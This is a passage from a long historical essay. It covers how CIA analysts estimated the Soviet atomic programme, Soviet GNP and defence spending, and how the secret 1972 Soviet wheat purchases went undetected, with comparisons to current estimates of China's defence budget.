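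The CIA's most probable date, mid-1953, also depended on the assumption that Western export controls were slowing the programme. In 1947 the analysts learned that the distillation plant at Bitterfeld was short of vacuum pumps and heat-resistant steel, and the American military command in Europe stopped supplies of both to the Soviet zone. Steury thinks that confidence in such controls probably explains why the forecasts of 1947 and 1948 moved towards 1953 or later. Lowenhaupt doubts that anyone can tell how much the controls delayed the Soviet work, although he thinks they pushed Soviet factories into making the equipment themselves.

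The CIA had even less information about the stages that followed uranium production. The production reactor started on 10 June 1948. Its operators removed the first fuel after about 100 days and let it cool for another 30 to 40 before chemists began to extract the plutonium. The first plutonium metal was ready on 16 April 1949. These steps left no trace at Bitterfeld. The plant even stopped distilling calcium for about a year from July 1948, while the reactor was making plutonium for the first bomb. Lowenhaupt believes it stopped because a distillation plant in the Soviet Union had taken over. Without other evidence, an analyst could just as easily have concluded that the programme was in trouble.

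The analysts were also unsure what kind of reactor the Soviet Union was building. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs either graphite or heavy water to slow its neutrons. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the CIA knew that the Soviet Union could make heavy water on a large scale, but did not know that it had chosen a graphite reactor to make its first plutonium. A heavy-water reactor tolerates many more impurities than a graphite one, so the strict Soviet purity limits for the calcium suggested graphite. Lowenhaupt thinks that he and his colleagues missed this because the United States used the same very pure uranium in both types of reactor.

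Calcium was a better guide to the size of the programme, but the analysts' figure was still too low. According to Diakov, the Soviet Union added three 300-megawatt graphite reactors to its first 100-megawatt one between April 1950 and September 1952. This brought their combined design power to 1,000 megawatts, twice what the analysts had inferred from the calcium in June 1947. Soviet officials had also ordered designs from Bitterfeld for a calcium plant in the Soviet Union, with an option to double the supply of calcium chloride, its raw material. Lowenhaupt regards that option as the clue he and his colleagues should have followed.

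According to Lowenhaupt, the early evidence was largely what encouraged the US Air Force to begin watching for a Soviet explosion two years before anyone expected one. The air force's monitoring system picked up radioactive debris from the test.

### A photograph of a control room

A country can also make a bomb from uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that splits easily. Soviet engineers separated it by gaseous diffusion, which repeatedly forces a uranium gas through porous barriers. The lighter uranium-235 passes through slightly faster, so the gas becomes richer in it at each step. The pumps use enormous amounts of electricity, and a plant's output is proportional to the power it consumes. By 1955 German scientists who had returned from the Soviet Union had helped the CIA identify the main plant as Verkh Neyvinsk, in the Urals north of Sverdlovsk. To estimate the plant's output, the CIA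 then needed to know how much electricity reached it.

Soviet planners tried to hide the atomic sites. In a 1945 letter quoted in Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, the physicist Igor Kurchatov urged the government to build its plutonium plant beside a lake, because steam from cooling towers would reveal it. The government also treated power generation and transmission in the Urals as secret. But the atomic plants drew on the same network as the region's cities and factories, and engineers had to run that network from a control room.

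In July 1958 the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk* published a photograph of the power control room in Sverdlovsk. Charles Reeves, a CIA analyst, had once controlled the Boston area's power supply from a similar room. As Lowenhaupt recounts in *The Decryption of a Picture*, the photograph showed a large diagram of power stations, substations and transmission lines on one wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped the photograph. Reeves did not know what the symbols meant or how much of the Urals the diagram covered.

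Reeves began with a large panel in one corner, whose arrangement of lines matched a Soviet trade journal's diagram of the Kama hydroelectric station, near Perm. Soviet publications also reported that two 220-kilovolt lines ran from Kama to a substation near Sverdlovsk, where they met a line from the south. He used this to identify several more panels. He suspected that certain dots represented generators, and tested the idea against the counts of a British delegation that had visited two of the power stations in 1957. The delegation had counted eight generators at one and five at the other, and the panels he had matched to those stations had eight and five dots.

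Over the next five months Reeves worked through 103 references in Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. American reconnaissance balloons had photographed strips cut through the forest for power lines. One picture showed that the Sverdlovsk substation lay well south of the city, and the width of one strip suggested it carried two 110-kilovolt lines.

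A Soviet book published for the 40th anniversary of electric power in the Urals helped Reeves fill in a section that the photograph left out. According to the book, a 102-mile line from the power station at Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk entered service in August 1951. When Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway, he reached Verkh Neyvinsk instead. A photograph from a balloon recovered in Iceland later showed that the line also bypassed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil. The station's purpose was therefore to supply the enrichment plant and another secret atomic site nearby.

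By April 1959 Reeves had found ten power lines feeding Verkh Neyvinsk. He estimated from the layout of the network and the output of the power stations that the lines supplied 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15%, about half of what the American plant at Oak Ridge used. His estimate for the plutonium site at Kyshtym was 150 megawatts, plus or minus 30%.

The CIA's economic research office was applying the residual method to the same question, subtracting ordinary consumption from the electricity that the atomic regions generated. Its analysts measured energy used over a period, in kilowatt-hours, which suited ordinary factories whose demand rises and falls, while Reeves measured power at a given moment, in megawatts. A plant that draws 1,000 megawatts continuously uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so each group could check the other's results.

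A small mistake about ordinary users could badly distort the economists' remainder, as with any residual. Reeves avoided this problem at Verkh Neyvinsk by tracing the lines that served the plant, but the economists could cover whole years, and the two approaches were useful together. Reeves and the economists spent another year reconstructing the power supply to the Urals atomic sites from 1947 to 1957.

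In July 1959 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh Neyvinsk. Detailed study of the pictures put the true power supply at roughly 900 megawatts, so Reeves's estimate was about 10% too high, within his margin of error. The CIA's managers had doubted that either method, or even both together, would give a reliable answer.

The CIA still had to estimate how much enriched uranium the plant could produce from its electricity. *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (Podvig, 2011) estimates the plant's capacity at the end of 1957 at about 0.9 million separative work units a year, the standard measure of enrichment effort. At 900 megawatts, that implies nearly 9,000 kilowatt-hours per unit, though this is only a rough ratio because the capacity and power figures are more than a year apart. American diffusion plants eventually needed only about 2,500. An analyst who knew the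 Soviet plant's exact power supply but assumed American efficiency at that level would have overestimated its output more than threefold. Bukharin reports that in 1965 American intelligence still had reasonably accurate figures for the power supplied to Soviet diffusion plants but was very unsure of their efficiency.

Gas centrifuges then weakened the link between electricity use and output, because they separate uranium by spinning the gas at high speed and need far less power than diffusion. In 1964 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to be producing much uranium-235 with them, partly because its diffusion plants were so large. A pilot plant with some 2,400 centrifuges had been running at Verkh Neyvinsk since 1957, the year before *Ogonëk* published its photograph. The first stage of a full-scale centrifuge plant opened there in 1964, and by 1966 the new plant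 had raised the site's capacity by about 40%.

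## The CIA's estimates of Soviet output and arms spending

While Reeves was tracing the power lines into a single plant, other CIA analysts were estimating the size of the whole Soviet economy and the share of it that went to the armed forces. The Soviet Union openly kept a large army but hid what it cost and how fast the cost was rising. According to *Estimating the Scale of Soviet Defence Expenditures*, the single defence figure it published each year stayed between 17 and 18 billion roubles from 1970 to 1984, a little over 2% of gross national product (GNP), the total value of what a country produces in a year. The CIA's estimates for those years were between two and five times as high.

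### Measuring the whole economy

Soviet statistics on civilian output were fuller but unreliable, because factory managers had to meet plan targets and gained by inflating their results. Long (2018), in *Rubles, Dollars, and Power*, repeats an example from the defence analysts Andrew Marshall and Abram Shulsky. Planners measured glass output by area, so factories made thinner glass, and more of it broke.

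The CIA therefore built its own measures, and Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, describes how. The agency's economists first tried to add up spending and remove the effect of price rises, but this mostly failed. They then estimated the growth of industry, farming, transport and other sectors separately and combined the results:

growth of GNP = sum of (each sector's share of GNP × its growth).

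If industry makes up 40% of GNP and grows by 7%, farming makes up 30% and does not grow, and everything else grows by 5%, GNP grows by 4.3%. Around 1960 the Soviet figures for industrial growth were about two percentage points above the CIA's. If industry grew by 9% instead of 7%, GNP growth would be 5.1%.

The shares came from national accounts, which break GNP down by the sector that produces it and by its use (consumption, investment, defence or administration). CIA economists pieced these accounts together from Soviet handbooks, journals and newspapers. The Soviet Union later published parts of its input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from the others. Vladimir Treml of Duke University and his colleagues partly reconstructed five of these tables, which gave the CIA better figures for the shares.

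These measures showed early that the Soviet economy was slowing. Industrial growth fell from 8.6% a year in 1956–59 to 6.7% in 1960–63, and farm output per person was lower in 1965 than in 1958. When the CIA estimated that GNP had grown by only 2.5% in 1963, President Lyndon Johnson sent a delegation to tell West European governments.

The economists also estimated how much of the growth came from adding workers and machines, and attributed the rest to higher productivity. Productivity growth in industry fell from nearly 5% a year in 1954–60 to about 2% in 1961–63. The economists expected the slowdown to last because the Soviet Union could not keep adding labour and capital at the old rate.

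Noren regards the agency's longer-term forecasts as remarkably accurate. A 1954 paper projected growth of 4.2% or 5.2% a year until 1975, and the CIA later put the actual rate at 5.1%. But this compares one CIA estimate with another, so it cannot reveal an error that affected both. Charles Wolf, an economist at RAND, thought the agency had overstated Soviet growth by at least a couple of percentage points a year and had neglected the poor quality of Soviet goods. In 1967 Gertrude Schroeder, a CIA economist, went around Moscow in shabby clothes to see how ordinary people lived, and concluded that the agency's comparisons overstated Soviet living standards much more than she had thought.

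Estimates of the size of the Soviet economy also depended on whether analysts used American or Soviet prices. For 1955 the CIA estimated Soviet GNP at 53% of American GNP in dollars but 27% in roubles. Each country tends to make more of what it can produce cheaply, so its output looks larger at the other country's prices. The agency usually quoted an average of the two figures, which was 38% for 1955. By 1983 the average was 55%, which the CIA described as an upper limit. Wolf thought the true figure was no more than 30%, while Noren doubts that realistic corrections would bring it below 40%.

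### The building-block method

Soviet national accounts could not show how much went to the armed forces, since much of that spending was hidden under other headings. So the CIA used the building-block method, counting forces and weapons and multiplying by unit costs. Its *Methods for Estimating the Costs of Soviet Defense Activities* describes the steps as of December 1976.

Analysts first estimated how many of each weapon the Soviet Union bought each year, then what an American factory would charge to make the Soviet design with American technology, wages and profit margins. Engineers costed a weapon in detail if they knew it well. Otherwise, analysts used formulas based on the costs of American weapons, or the price of the nearest American equivalent. They took rouble prices from Soviet sources when they had them. When they did not, they multiplied the dollar cost by a conversion ratio,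 estimated from similar goods whose prices they knew in both currencies. Finally, they added spending on pay, maintenance, construction and research.

The table below works through the method for a small force, with invented figures.

| Item | Quantity | Unit cost in dollars | Total in dollars | Unit cost in roubles | Total in roubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 1,000 | 600,000 | 600 million | 240,000 | 240 million |
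| Soldiers, one year | 100,000 | 12,000 | 1,200 million | 1,500 | 150 million |
| Total | | | 1,800 million | | 390 million |

The soldiers account for two thirds of the cost in dollars but less than 40% in roubles, because American wages are much higher than a Soviet conscript's pay. The actual estimates showed the same pattern, with pay, maintenance and other operating costs making up over 65% of the dollar total and about 40% of the rouble total.

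The rouble price of the tanks is based on a ratio of 0.4 roubles to the dollar. If analysts obtain a Soviet price list and find that the right ratio is 0.8, the tanks cost 480 million roubles and the total rises by 62%, to 630 million, even though the number of tanks and their dollar cost stay the same.

Analysts could compare the rouble total with Soviet GNP to show the burden on the economy, and the dollar total with the American defence budget. The Pentagon used the dollar total to ask Congress for more money. But dollar prices made the Soviet effort look larger. Noren reports that from 1973 to 1987 Soviet defence activities exceeded American ones by 21% in dollars, but by only 7% in a rough rouble calculation.

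The quality of the CIA's evidence varied widely. Its construction estimates drew on a sample of about 95% of missile sites, airfields and nuclear stores, but 5% or less of ground force bases. Its rouble prices were best for ships, because it had a published Soviet cost model based on merchant vessels. For artillery and ammunition, it used ratios from tanks and motor vehicles. Research and development, about a fifth of the rouble total, was the only part that came from Soviet financial data, and the agency had the least confidence in it.

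### The 1976 revision

In May 1976 the CIA published new rouble estimates, based on what it called "an unusually large body of new information". The table below compares them with those of a year earlier, all at 1970 prices.

| | Earlier estimate | 1976 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Defence spending in 1970 | 29 billion roubles | 40–50 billion roubles |
| Defence spending in 1975 | 34 billion roubles | 55–60 billion roubles |
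| Annual growth, 1970–75 | 3% | 4–5% |
| Share of GNP | under 8% | 11–13% |

People in Washington spoke of a doubling, although the rouble figures had risen by between 38% and 76%. About 90% of the increase came from new knowledge of Soviet prices and costs, as in the tank example. The CIA's view of Soviet military strength hardly changed, but it had learned that the same army was costing the Soviet economy much more than it had estimated.

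*CIA Estimates of Soviet Military Expenditure* (Becker, 1980) describes a "chorus of frank disbelief" at this explanation. Critics who thought the agency had been underestimating the Soviet threat took the new figures as proof. Les Aspin, a Democratic congressman, argued instead that if defence was already such a heavy burden, the Soviet Union would struggle to expand its forces much further. Both sides relied on the same estimate, which could not show whether Soviet leaders were more determined or their factories less efficient.

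Noren notes that confidence in the money estimates fell just as satellites and other improved technical collection were making counts of Soviet forces and weapons much better. Becker points out that satellites could not photograph the inside of a factory or reveal a price. The number of missiles and tanks would therefore have been a better guide to a hidden buildup than their total cost in roubles.

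### The 1977 oil forecast

The CIA applied its industry studies to oil, which, along with gas, was the Soviet Union's main source of foreign currency. In June 1976 it predicted output of 590 million tonnes in 1980, below the Soviet plan of 620–640 million but enough to make the country self-sufficient in energy. Nine months later the agency published *The Impending Soviet Oil Crisis*. The paper predicted that output would peak at 550–600 million tonnes between 1978 and the early 1980s and then fall sharply, and that the Soviet Union might become a net importer.

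According to Noren, output reached 603 million tonnes in 1980 and 616 million in 1983, dipped to 595 million in 1985 and recovered to 624 million in 1987 and 1988. The peak was only 4% above the top of the CIA's range, but the sharp fall it had predicted did not come in those years.

The agency had correctly identified two problems that eventually reduced output. Water was seeping into existing wells, and new discoveries were too small to replace the oil being pumped. But it underestimated the oil reserves, as its predecessors had underestimated Soviet supplies of uranium ore in the 1940s. It also did not expect Moscow to move so much money and equipment into Siberia in the middle of a five-year plan. A government that sets its own priorities can postpone a shortage for years by taking resources from other sectors, so an analyst who correctly identifies a constraint may still get the date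 wrong.

### The missed slowdown

The CIA also took too long to notice that Soviet arms purchases had stopped growing. In 1977 it expected defence spending to go on rising by 4–5% a year because so many weapons programmes were under way. A study it published in April 1981, based on more than 40 research projects, concluded that spending would have to rise throughout the 1980s to support those programmes. A review in 1982 reached a similar conclusion.

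By then analysts had also re-examined their physical estimates and found that Soviet weapons purchases had been roughly flat since 1976. The CIA announced this "procurement plateau" in 1983. Growth in total defence spending had slowed too. Noren recalls that senior CIA officials and the Defense Department strongly resisted these findings, at a time when President Ronald Reagan was rapidly increasing American military spending.

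Soviet arms purchases remained large even though they had stopped growing. Between 1976 and 1983 the Soviet Union bought 1,100 intercontinental missiles, about 5,000 fighter aircraft and more than 15,000 tanks, according to the CIA's *Rubles* (1985), a set of papers for the National Security Council. The agency was unsure why growth had stopped, but suggested trouble with new technology, bottlenecks in transport and a decision to modernise industry first. Analysts drafted a paper arguing that the slowdown was probably built into the Soviet five-year plan, but the CIA never issued it.

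Measurement error probably accounts for less than half of the delay. If analysts expect purchases to grow by 4.5% a year, and each annual estimate may be off by 10% in either direction, a halt in growth takes until the third year, here 1979, to open a gap larger than the possible error. The analysts' expectations and the institutional resistance help explain the other four years. Noren cites the episode as a lesson in accepting new evidence without delay. A buildup that raised growth by the same amount would have been just as hard to measure, though officials who expected one might have accepted it sooner.

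According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, both estimated that Soviet military purchases had grown by about 1% a year from 1975 to 1981. For the next three years, the CIA kept its estimate at 1%, while the DIA estimated 3% to 4%. The DIA followed 350 major weapons systems, whereas the CIA tried to cover everything the armed forces bought. The CIA acknowledged that its evidence was weaker for the most recent years, which the government most needed to understand.

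### Lee and Rosefielde

Two outside critics thought that Soviet arms purchases were growing much faster than the CIA believed. William T. Lee, a former CIA analyst, applied the residual method to the Soviet machinery industry:

arms purchases = machinery output − machinery for investment − consumer durables − other civilian uses.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Reagan Defense Budget* reports Lee's conclusion that Soviet arms purchases had grown by 14% a year since 1970, a rate at which they would nearly quadruple in ten years. Lee's method did not require counting weapons or guessing their prices.

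An exaggerated figure for total machinery output could account for much of that growth. The CIA estimated in 1985 that more than a quarter of machinery output went to the armed forces. Suppose output is 100, of which 25 is arms, and both arms and civilian machinery grow by 5%. If Soviet statistics overstate total growth as 7%, an analyst who measures civilian machinery correctly will subtract 78.75 from 107 and get 28.25 for arms, an apparent growth of 13%. If the civilian figures are exaggerated to the same degree, the residual grows by only 7%. Lee's result therefore depends heavily on whether rising machinery prices reflected better products or disguised inflation, and on whether the total and civilian figures treated those prices in the same way.

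Rosefielde, in *False Science* (1982), attacked the building-block method itself and charged that it understated the growth of the Soviet arsenal. The method could produce this error because some of the costing formulas the CIA was using in 1976 dated from 1959 and 1960, and a formula based on old weapons may miss the cost of improvements in newer ones. A count of tanks would not reveal the error, because a new tank and an old one each count as one.

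Becker replied to such criticisms before a House subcommittee in 1980. He argued that the building-block method was indispensable because it showed how the money was divided, for example between missiles and ground forces, while the alternatives gave only a total. The alternatives also had estimation problems, but he wanted the CIA to keep using them as a check and called them "complements". He thought some undercounting of Soviet forces was possible, or even likely, but saw little evidence that it was large. He was more worried about the conversion ratios because the agency was still using 1970 prices. Becker knew the estimates well, but he was not a complete outsider because he had served on the CIA's advisory panel.

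Noren and Noel Firth, who together wrote a history of the estimates, defended the building-block figures as the only ones based on the intelligence agencies' counts of actual forces. Noren argues that without them, the remaining estimates would have shown Soviet defence spending growing by more than 10% a year, and the United States would have spent much more in response. His argument is about the estimates' influence, which they could have had even if they were somewhat too low. Noren is also defending his own agency's work.

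### What later Russian evidence settled

Evidence that emerged as the Soviet Union opened up supported the CIA on the trend more than on the level. Noren finds that the agency's final estimates are consistent with what is now known of changes in Soviet policy and with what Soviet leaders said about arms production after 1985, but not with continuous growth of 14% a year. He does not claim that this proves the estimates right.

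The share of Soviet output that went to defence remained in dispute. The CIA's later estimates put it at 14–16% of GNP from 1960 to 1990, and a broader measure that included aid to allies was 16–18% in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis in the early 1980s, had suspected a figure between 25% and 40%. Long cites the Russian historian Irina Bystrova, who concluded that the Soviet military-industrial complex accounted for about 25% of national output in the 1980s. Her figure is not strictly comparable with the CIA's, because the complex also made civilian goods, but Wolf also thought the military burden was close to 25%.

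Part of the disagreement is about the size of the Soviet economy rather than the army. Forces that take 15% of an economy half the size of America's would take 25% of an economy 30% the size of America's. Wolf's low estimate of Soviet GNP is therefore consistent with his high estimate of the defence burden, even if the CIA counted every weapon correctly.

A committee of economists reviewed the CIA's work for Congress in the late 1980s. Its chairman, James Millar, said it had found most reports on Soviet growth "accurate, illuminating, and timely". But the committee thought the estimates of defence spending rested on thin data and questionable methods.

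### Estimating China's defence budget

Analysts now disagree about China's military spending in much the same way. China's official defence budget for 2023 was about $225 billion, compared with $858 billion for the United States. *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget* (Beaver, 2024) collects several higher estimates. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), whose figures are the most widely used, put Chinese spending at $290 billion. The Australian economist Peter Robertson estimated it at 59% of the American budget, or about $500 billion at the 2023 level. Senator Dan Sullivan said that an internal US government document gave a figure of about $700 billion.

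Some of the gap comes from what the official budget leaves out. Beaver cites a RAND study that found the budget excluded foreign weapons purchases, paramilitary forces, nuclear weapons and subsidies to arms makers. China says its equipment budget covers research and development, but Beaver doubts this because the Soviet Union left military research out of its published figure.

The rest comes from prices and can be very large. China spent about $87 billion on military personnel in 2021. Its personnel cost roughly a quarter as much as Americans, after adjusting for skill, so Beaver values the same force at $356 billion. This adjustment adds about $270 billion, more than China's whole official defence budget for 2023, without uncovering any hidden spending. It uses the same method as the CIA's dollar comparison and has the same bias, because valuing a large, low-paid army at American wages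 makes it look expensive. Beaver, who works for the Heritage Foundation, presents the higher figures as a corrective to arguments for cutting American defence spending.

SIPRI also disagreed with the CIA in the 1970s. It relied heavily on official Soviet statistics and reported arms spending of about $63 billion a year in the early 1970s, followed by a slight fall. The CIA's dollar estimates were more than twice as high and rising. In 1979 SIPRI raised its figures for the decade substantially.

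Beaver argues that building-block estimates should be easier to make for China than for the Soviet Union, because China's economy is much more closely connected to world markets and its prices are easier to find. He wants the US government to rebuild the offices that made these estimates for the Soviet Union and to publish their work. Publication would matter most for a total such as the $700 billion, which doesn't show on its own how much comes from additional weapons, from spending outside the official budget or from the conversion into American prices. Only the additional weapons would be evidence of a larger buildup.

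## The secret Soviet grain purchases of 1972

The Soviet Union could hide its arms spending for decades, but a bad harvest forced it to buy grain abroad. Between 5 July and 2 August 1972, its grain trading agency, Exportkhleb, agreed to buy about 428 million bushels (11.7 million tonnes) of American wheat for roughly $700 million. This was 28% of that year's American crop and more than a fifth of the wheat traded worldwide in a normal year. The American wheat price had risen only 7% by the time the agency finished buying.

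### The failed harvest

January 1972 was extremely cold in the Soviet Union, and little snow protected the young winter wheat. Farmers sowed extra grain in the spring to make up for the losses, but a hot, dry summer damaged the spring crop too. The government had also promised to raise the protein in people's diets by 25% in five years, so it needed grain for livestock as well as for bread.

Exportkhleb had an obvious motive for secrecy, since sellers charge more when they know a customer needs to buy a lot. *Exporters' Profits On Sales Of U.S. Wheat To Russia*, a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that five of the six sellers charged an average of $1.61 a bushel for the main type of wheat. By 25 September the export price was $2.40. At that price the whole purchase would have cost about $335 million more.

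### Six companies that did not talk to one another

Two Soviet teams were in Washington at the end of June. According to *Washington Star* reporter John Fialka, one negotiated a credit agreement with American officials while the other, led by Exportkhleb's president Nikolai Belousov, telephoned grain companies from a hotel suite.

The companies gave their own accounts in the House Committee on Agriculture's *Sale of Wheat to Russia* (1972), the record of that September's hearings. The buyers asked Continental Grain for offers on 30 June, and by 5 July it had sold them 4 million tonnes of wheat. They met Cargill on 1 July but asked only about maize and barley. According to Fialka, when Cargill's chief trader mentioned wheat, they changed the subject back to maize. They then told the Cargill team to go home, and for nine days the company could not find the buyers. On 7 July they told another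 company, Bunge, that they wanted an offer for wheat and had no interest in maize, barley or soybeans.

The sellers also had reason to keep the deals secret, because each was promising wheat that it mostly did not yet own, and a competitor who knew this could have bought the wheat first and driven up the price. On 4 July, the day before the first sale, the five companies that let GAO examine their records had together sold 6.5 million bushels more than they had bought. Cargill told the committee that it kept the size of its deals secret from competitors, not from the public, but the public was not informed either.

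Futures regulations also slowed the spread of information. A grain exporter could buy futures contracts to cover a sale it had already made, but could hold no more than 2 million bushels as a bet on future sales. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, prices reflect private information because people who have it trade on it, but the law limited how much the best-informed companies could trade.

Some members of Congress suspected that the companies had inside information. Clarence Palmby, an assistant secretary of agriculture who had discussed grain credit in Moscow in April, joined Continental on 8 June. On 2 July he took two of the Soviet buyers sightseeing, but he said they did not discuss business. GAO found no sign that the exporters had stocked up beforehand, and their results on the Soviet sales ranged from a profit of 2 cents a bushel to a loss of 1.9 cents. The sixth company, Louis Dreyfus,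 refused to let GAO see its records.

### Week by week

The table below gives GAO's prices for hard red winter wheat, which made up most of the purchase, on the first trading day of each week. The American price is for wheat loaded on a ship at a Gulf or Atlantic port. The government paid exporters a subsidy to cover the gap between that price and a lower world price. The export price is the American price minus the subsidy. The subsidy shown is the rate that took effect that afternoon.

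| 1972 | American price per bushel | Subsidy | Export price | Events that week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July | $1.68 | $0.05 | $1.63 | Continental sells 4 million tonnes; President Nixon announces the credit agreement |
| 10 July | $1.72 | $0.09 | $1.63 | Continental's total reaches 5 million tonnes; Cargill, Dreyfus and Cook sell |
| 17 July | $1.74 | $0.11 | $1.63 | Cook and Garnac sell; the buyers leave |
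| 24 July | $1.79 | $0.14 | $1.65 | No known sales |
| 31 July | $1.80 | $0.16 | $1.64 | The buyers return; five companies sell |
| 7 August | $2.05 | $0.31 | $1.74 | *Washington Post* reports grain sales of up to $1 billion |
| 14 August | $2.05 | $0.36 | $1.69 | A government analyst cuts the Soviet harvest forecast |
| 21 August | $2.11 | $0.38 | $1.73 | Government stops holding down the export price |
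| 28 August | $2.10 | $0.37 | $1.73 | Exporters claim a special 47-cent subsidy on earlier sales |
| 5 September | $2.19 | $0.30 | $1.89 | An official puts Soviet purchases of American wheat at 10–11 million tonnes |
| 11 September | $2.21 | $0.29 | $1.92 | House hearings begin |
| 18 September | $2.49 | $0.23 | $2.26 | Government suspends the subsidy |
| 25 September | $2.40 | none | $2.40 | |

Traders could attribute the July price rise to the publicly announced credit agreement, which committed the Soviet Union to buy at least $200 million of American grain in the first year. But three days before the announcement, Continental had already sold the Soviets wheat worth about $235 million at the average price GAO reported. Traders who read the news therefore learned that a large customer was coming, but not that it had already bought more than the year's minimum.

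By the time the buyers flew home, around 21 July, the companies had sold at least 6.8 million tonnes, and Cargill's chief trader had the impression that the buying was over. But rumours were growing, and by 28 July Cargill had worked out from government figures how much hard red winter wheat was left for exceptional orders. When the buyers returned, the company asked them to name the most they would buy, and they refused. The price rose from $1.81 on 2 August to $2.05 on 7 August, after the last sale.

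According to Fialka, the public learned the scale of the purchases through a series of calls to a trade publication in August. The caller gave the name "John Smith" and claimed to belong to a British intelligence unit, but nobody established who it was.

The detection lag was about a month, counted from the first sale to the August price jump. A public official gave a roughly correct tonnage on 7 September, nine weeks after the first sale and five weeks after the last. Details were still hard to obtain. The CIA memo *Washington Star Articles, 'Big Soviet Wheat Deal,' Parts 1 and 2* (31 October 1972) described the newspaper's breakdown by company as the most complete so far. The newspaper's total of 11.15 million tonnes was slightly higher than the agency's own estimate.

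### What the Department of Agriculture knew

The department knew about the bad harvest before the first sale. On 26 June the American agricultural attaché in Moscow reported that a third of the winter grain had been lost and that the Soviet Union might buy more wheat later in the year. On 5 July he estimated that the total grain harvest would be 10 million tonnes smaller than in 1971. The *Star* accused the department of suppressing that estimate, but the CIA memo called this a blatant error, because the department had used the figure in a public report on 14 July.

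The department handled the next estimate less openly. In August Fletcher Pope, its specialist on Soviet crops, cut the forecast from 175 to 165 million tonnes. The report of 18 August went only to selected officials because some colleagues disagreed with the new figure. Earl Butz, the secretary of agriculture, defended this as normal practice. Publishing the figure earlier might have helped farmers who had not yet sold their wheat, but it would not have exposed the purchases in time, because Exportkhleb had already finished buying.

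The department did not know how much the companies had sold. Butz told the committee that neither the exporters nor the buyers had disclosed the amount, and that the final total surprised everyone, "including the Russians themselves". But the department had two sets of records that reflected the sales.

Companies had to register exports to claim the subsidy, and in July they registered 153 million bushels, about a quarter of the previous year's wheat exports. The department's Commodity Exchange Authority, which regulated futures trading, also collected reports of the companies' positions. Continental bought 55 million bushels of wheat futures in July, nearly four times as much as in July 1971, and sold 205 million bushels of physical wheat, up from 13 million a year earlier.

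GAO concluded that comparing the position reports would have alerted the department sooner if companies had filed them properly. The officials who ran the subsidy did not receive the reports. The assistant secretary in charge began receiving them only around July 1973, and told GAO he had just discovered they were available. He and the head of the Authority doubted they would have helped much, because companies filed their physical positions weekly and did not separate export from domestic business. Those are reasonable objections to using the reports to measure Soviet demand, but weaker ones to using them as a warning, since Continental's physical sales had risen almost sixteenfold.

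### The price rule and the wheat price

The price rule from the first section uses the purchase as a share of the market. Because wheat is traded between countries, the relevant market is the world outside the Soviet Union, where the harvest was roughly 250 million tonnes a year. Soviet purchases of American wheat were about 4.7% of that. With Berry and colleagues' combined elasticity of 0.16, the predicted price rise is 29%. The Soviet Union also bought wheat from Canada, Australia, France and probably West Germany. An American official estimated the total at 17 to 18 million tonnes, which implies a rise of about 45%.

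| | Rise in the American price since 3 July | Rise in the export price since 3 July |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August (all sales agreed) | 7% | under 1% |
| 1 September | 29% | 15% |
| 25 September | 42% | 47% |

The rule predicted the September prices quite well, but the August prices were far too low, for three reasons.

The first was ignorance. Traders could not react to orders they did not know about, and each seller knew only its own.

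Stocks, which the price rule ignores, also softened the effect. *The Russian Wheat Deal* (Luttrell, 1973), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, put the wheat available for the season at 2,417 million bushels. Americans and their foreign customers had been using about 1,516 million a year, leaving some 900 million, more than twice what the Soviet Union bought. The US government had spent two decades trying to get rid of such surpluses, so even a trader who knew the full size of the Soviet purchases might have expected only a modest price rise. On 15 August, after the press had reported the sales, May 1973 futures closed at $1.85 a bushel in Chicago, only a few cents above the current price there. In May, farmers were getting $2.71.

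The export subsidy held down the price that foreign customers paid. The department aimed to keep that price near $1.63 and raised the subsidy whenever the American price went up. From 3 July to 4 August the American price rose by 27 cents and the export price by less than a cent. Foreign buyers therefore had no reason to buy less, which pushed the American price up further. The largest wheat purchase in the market was visible in the subsidy, which rose from 5 cents to 31 cents over the same month, but not in the export price. The government had budgeted $67 million for the subsidy that year and paid $316 million, about half of it on the Soviet sales.

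The close match in September is partly luck. The elasticities are for four staple crops combined, whereas wheat buyers can switch to other grains, which should make the price rise smaller. But GAO found that the Soviet purchases led other countries to buy early to secure their own supplies, which made the rise larger.

By August 1973 the price American farmers received had almost tripled, from $1.51 to $4.45. GAO blamed the Soviet sales for a dramatic rise in prices. Luttrell agreed that the sales contributed but argued that critics were judging with hindsight, since poor harvests elsewhere, a collapse in Peru's output of fish meal for animal feed, and changes in exchange rates also pushed prices up. The futures prices support his point about hindsight. They also show how quickly other causes can obscure the effect of a hidden purchase, so an analyst who starts with the 1973 price will badly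 overestimate that effect.

### Export reporting and crop monitoring

In August 1973 Congress ordered the department to monitor export sales, and from October exporters had to report them every week. Later rules require exporters to report a sale of 100,000 tonnes or more to one destination by the next business day. The smallest wheat sale that any company described to the committee was exactly 100,000 tonnes. Under the next-day rule, Continental's first sale would have become public on 6 July, before any other company had sold the Soviet Union any wheat.

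The reporting system had gaps from the start. The Federation of American Scientists (1973) warned that even a perfect system could not give precise figures, because companies could sell through overseas subsidiaries or supply grain from other countries. Continental's contracts with Exportkhleb already allowed the company to fill part of the order with foreign grain. GAO's *Issues Surrounding the Management of Agricultural Exports* (1977), which examined the Soviet purchases of 1974 and 1975, still found that the system needed to provide more accurate and timely data. According to Time's *Another Soviet Grain Sting*, Soviet buyers later secretly contracted for 18 to 20 million tonnes from Australia, Canada, India and the United States before Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev revealed another poor harvest. In 1972, American companies alone had sold the Soviet Union more than 19 million tonnes of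 wheat, feed grains and soybeans, according to World Perspectives' *Catching Up on Exports Sales*.

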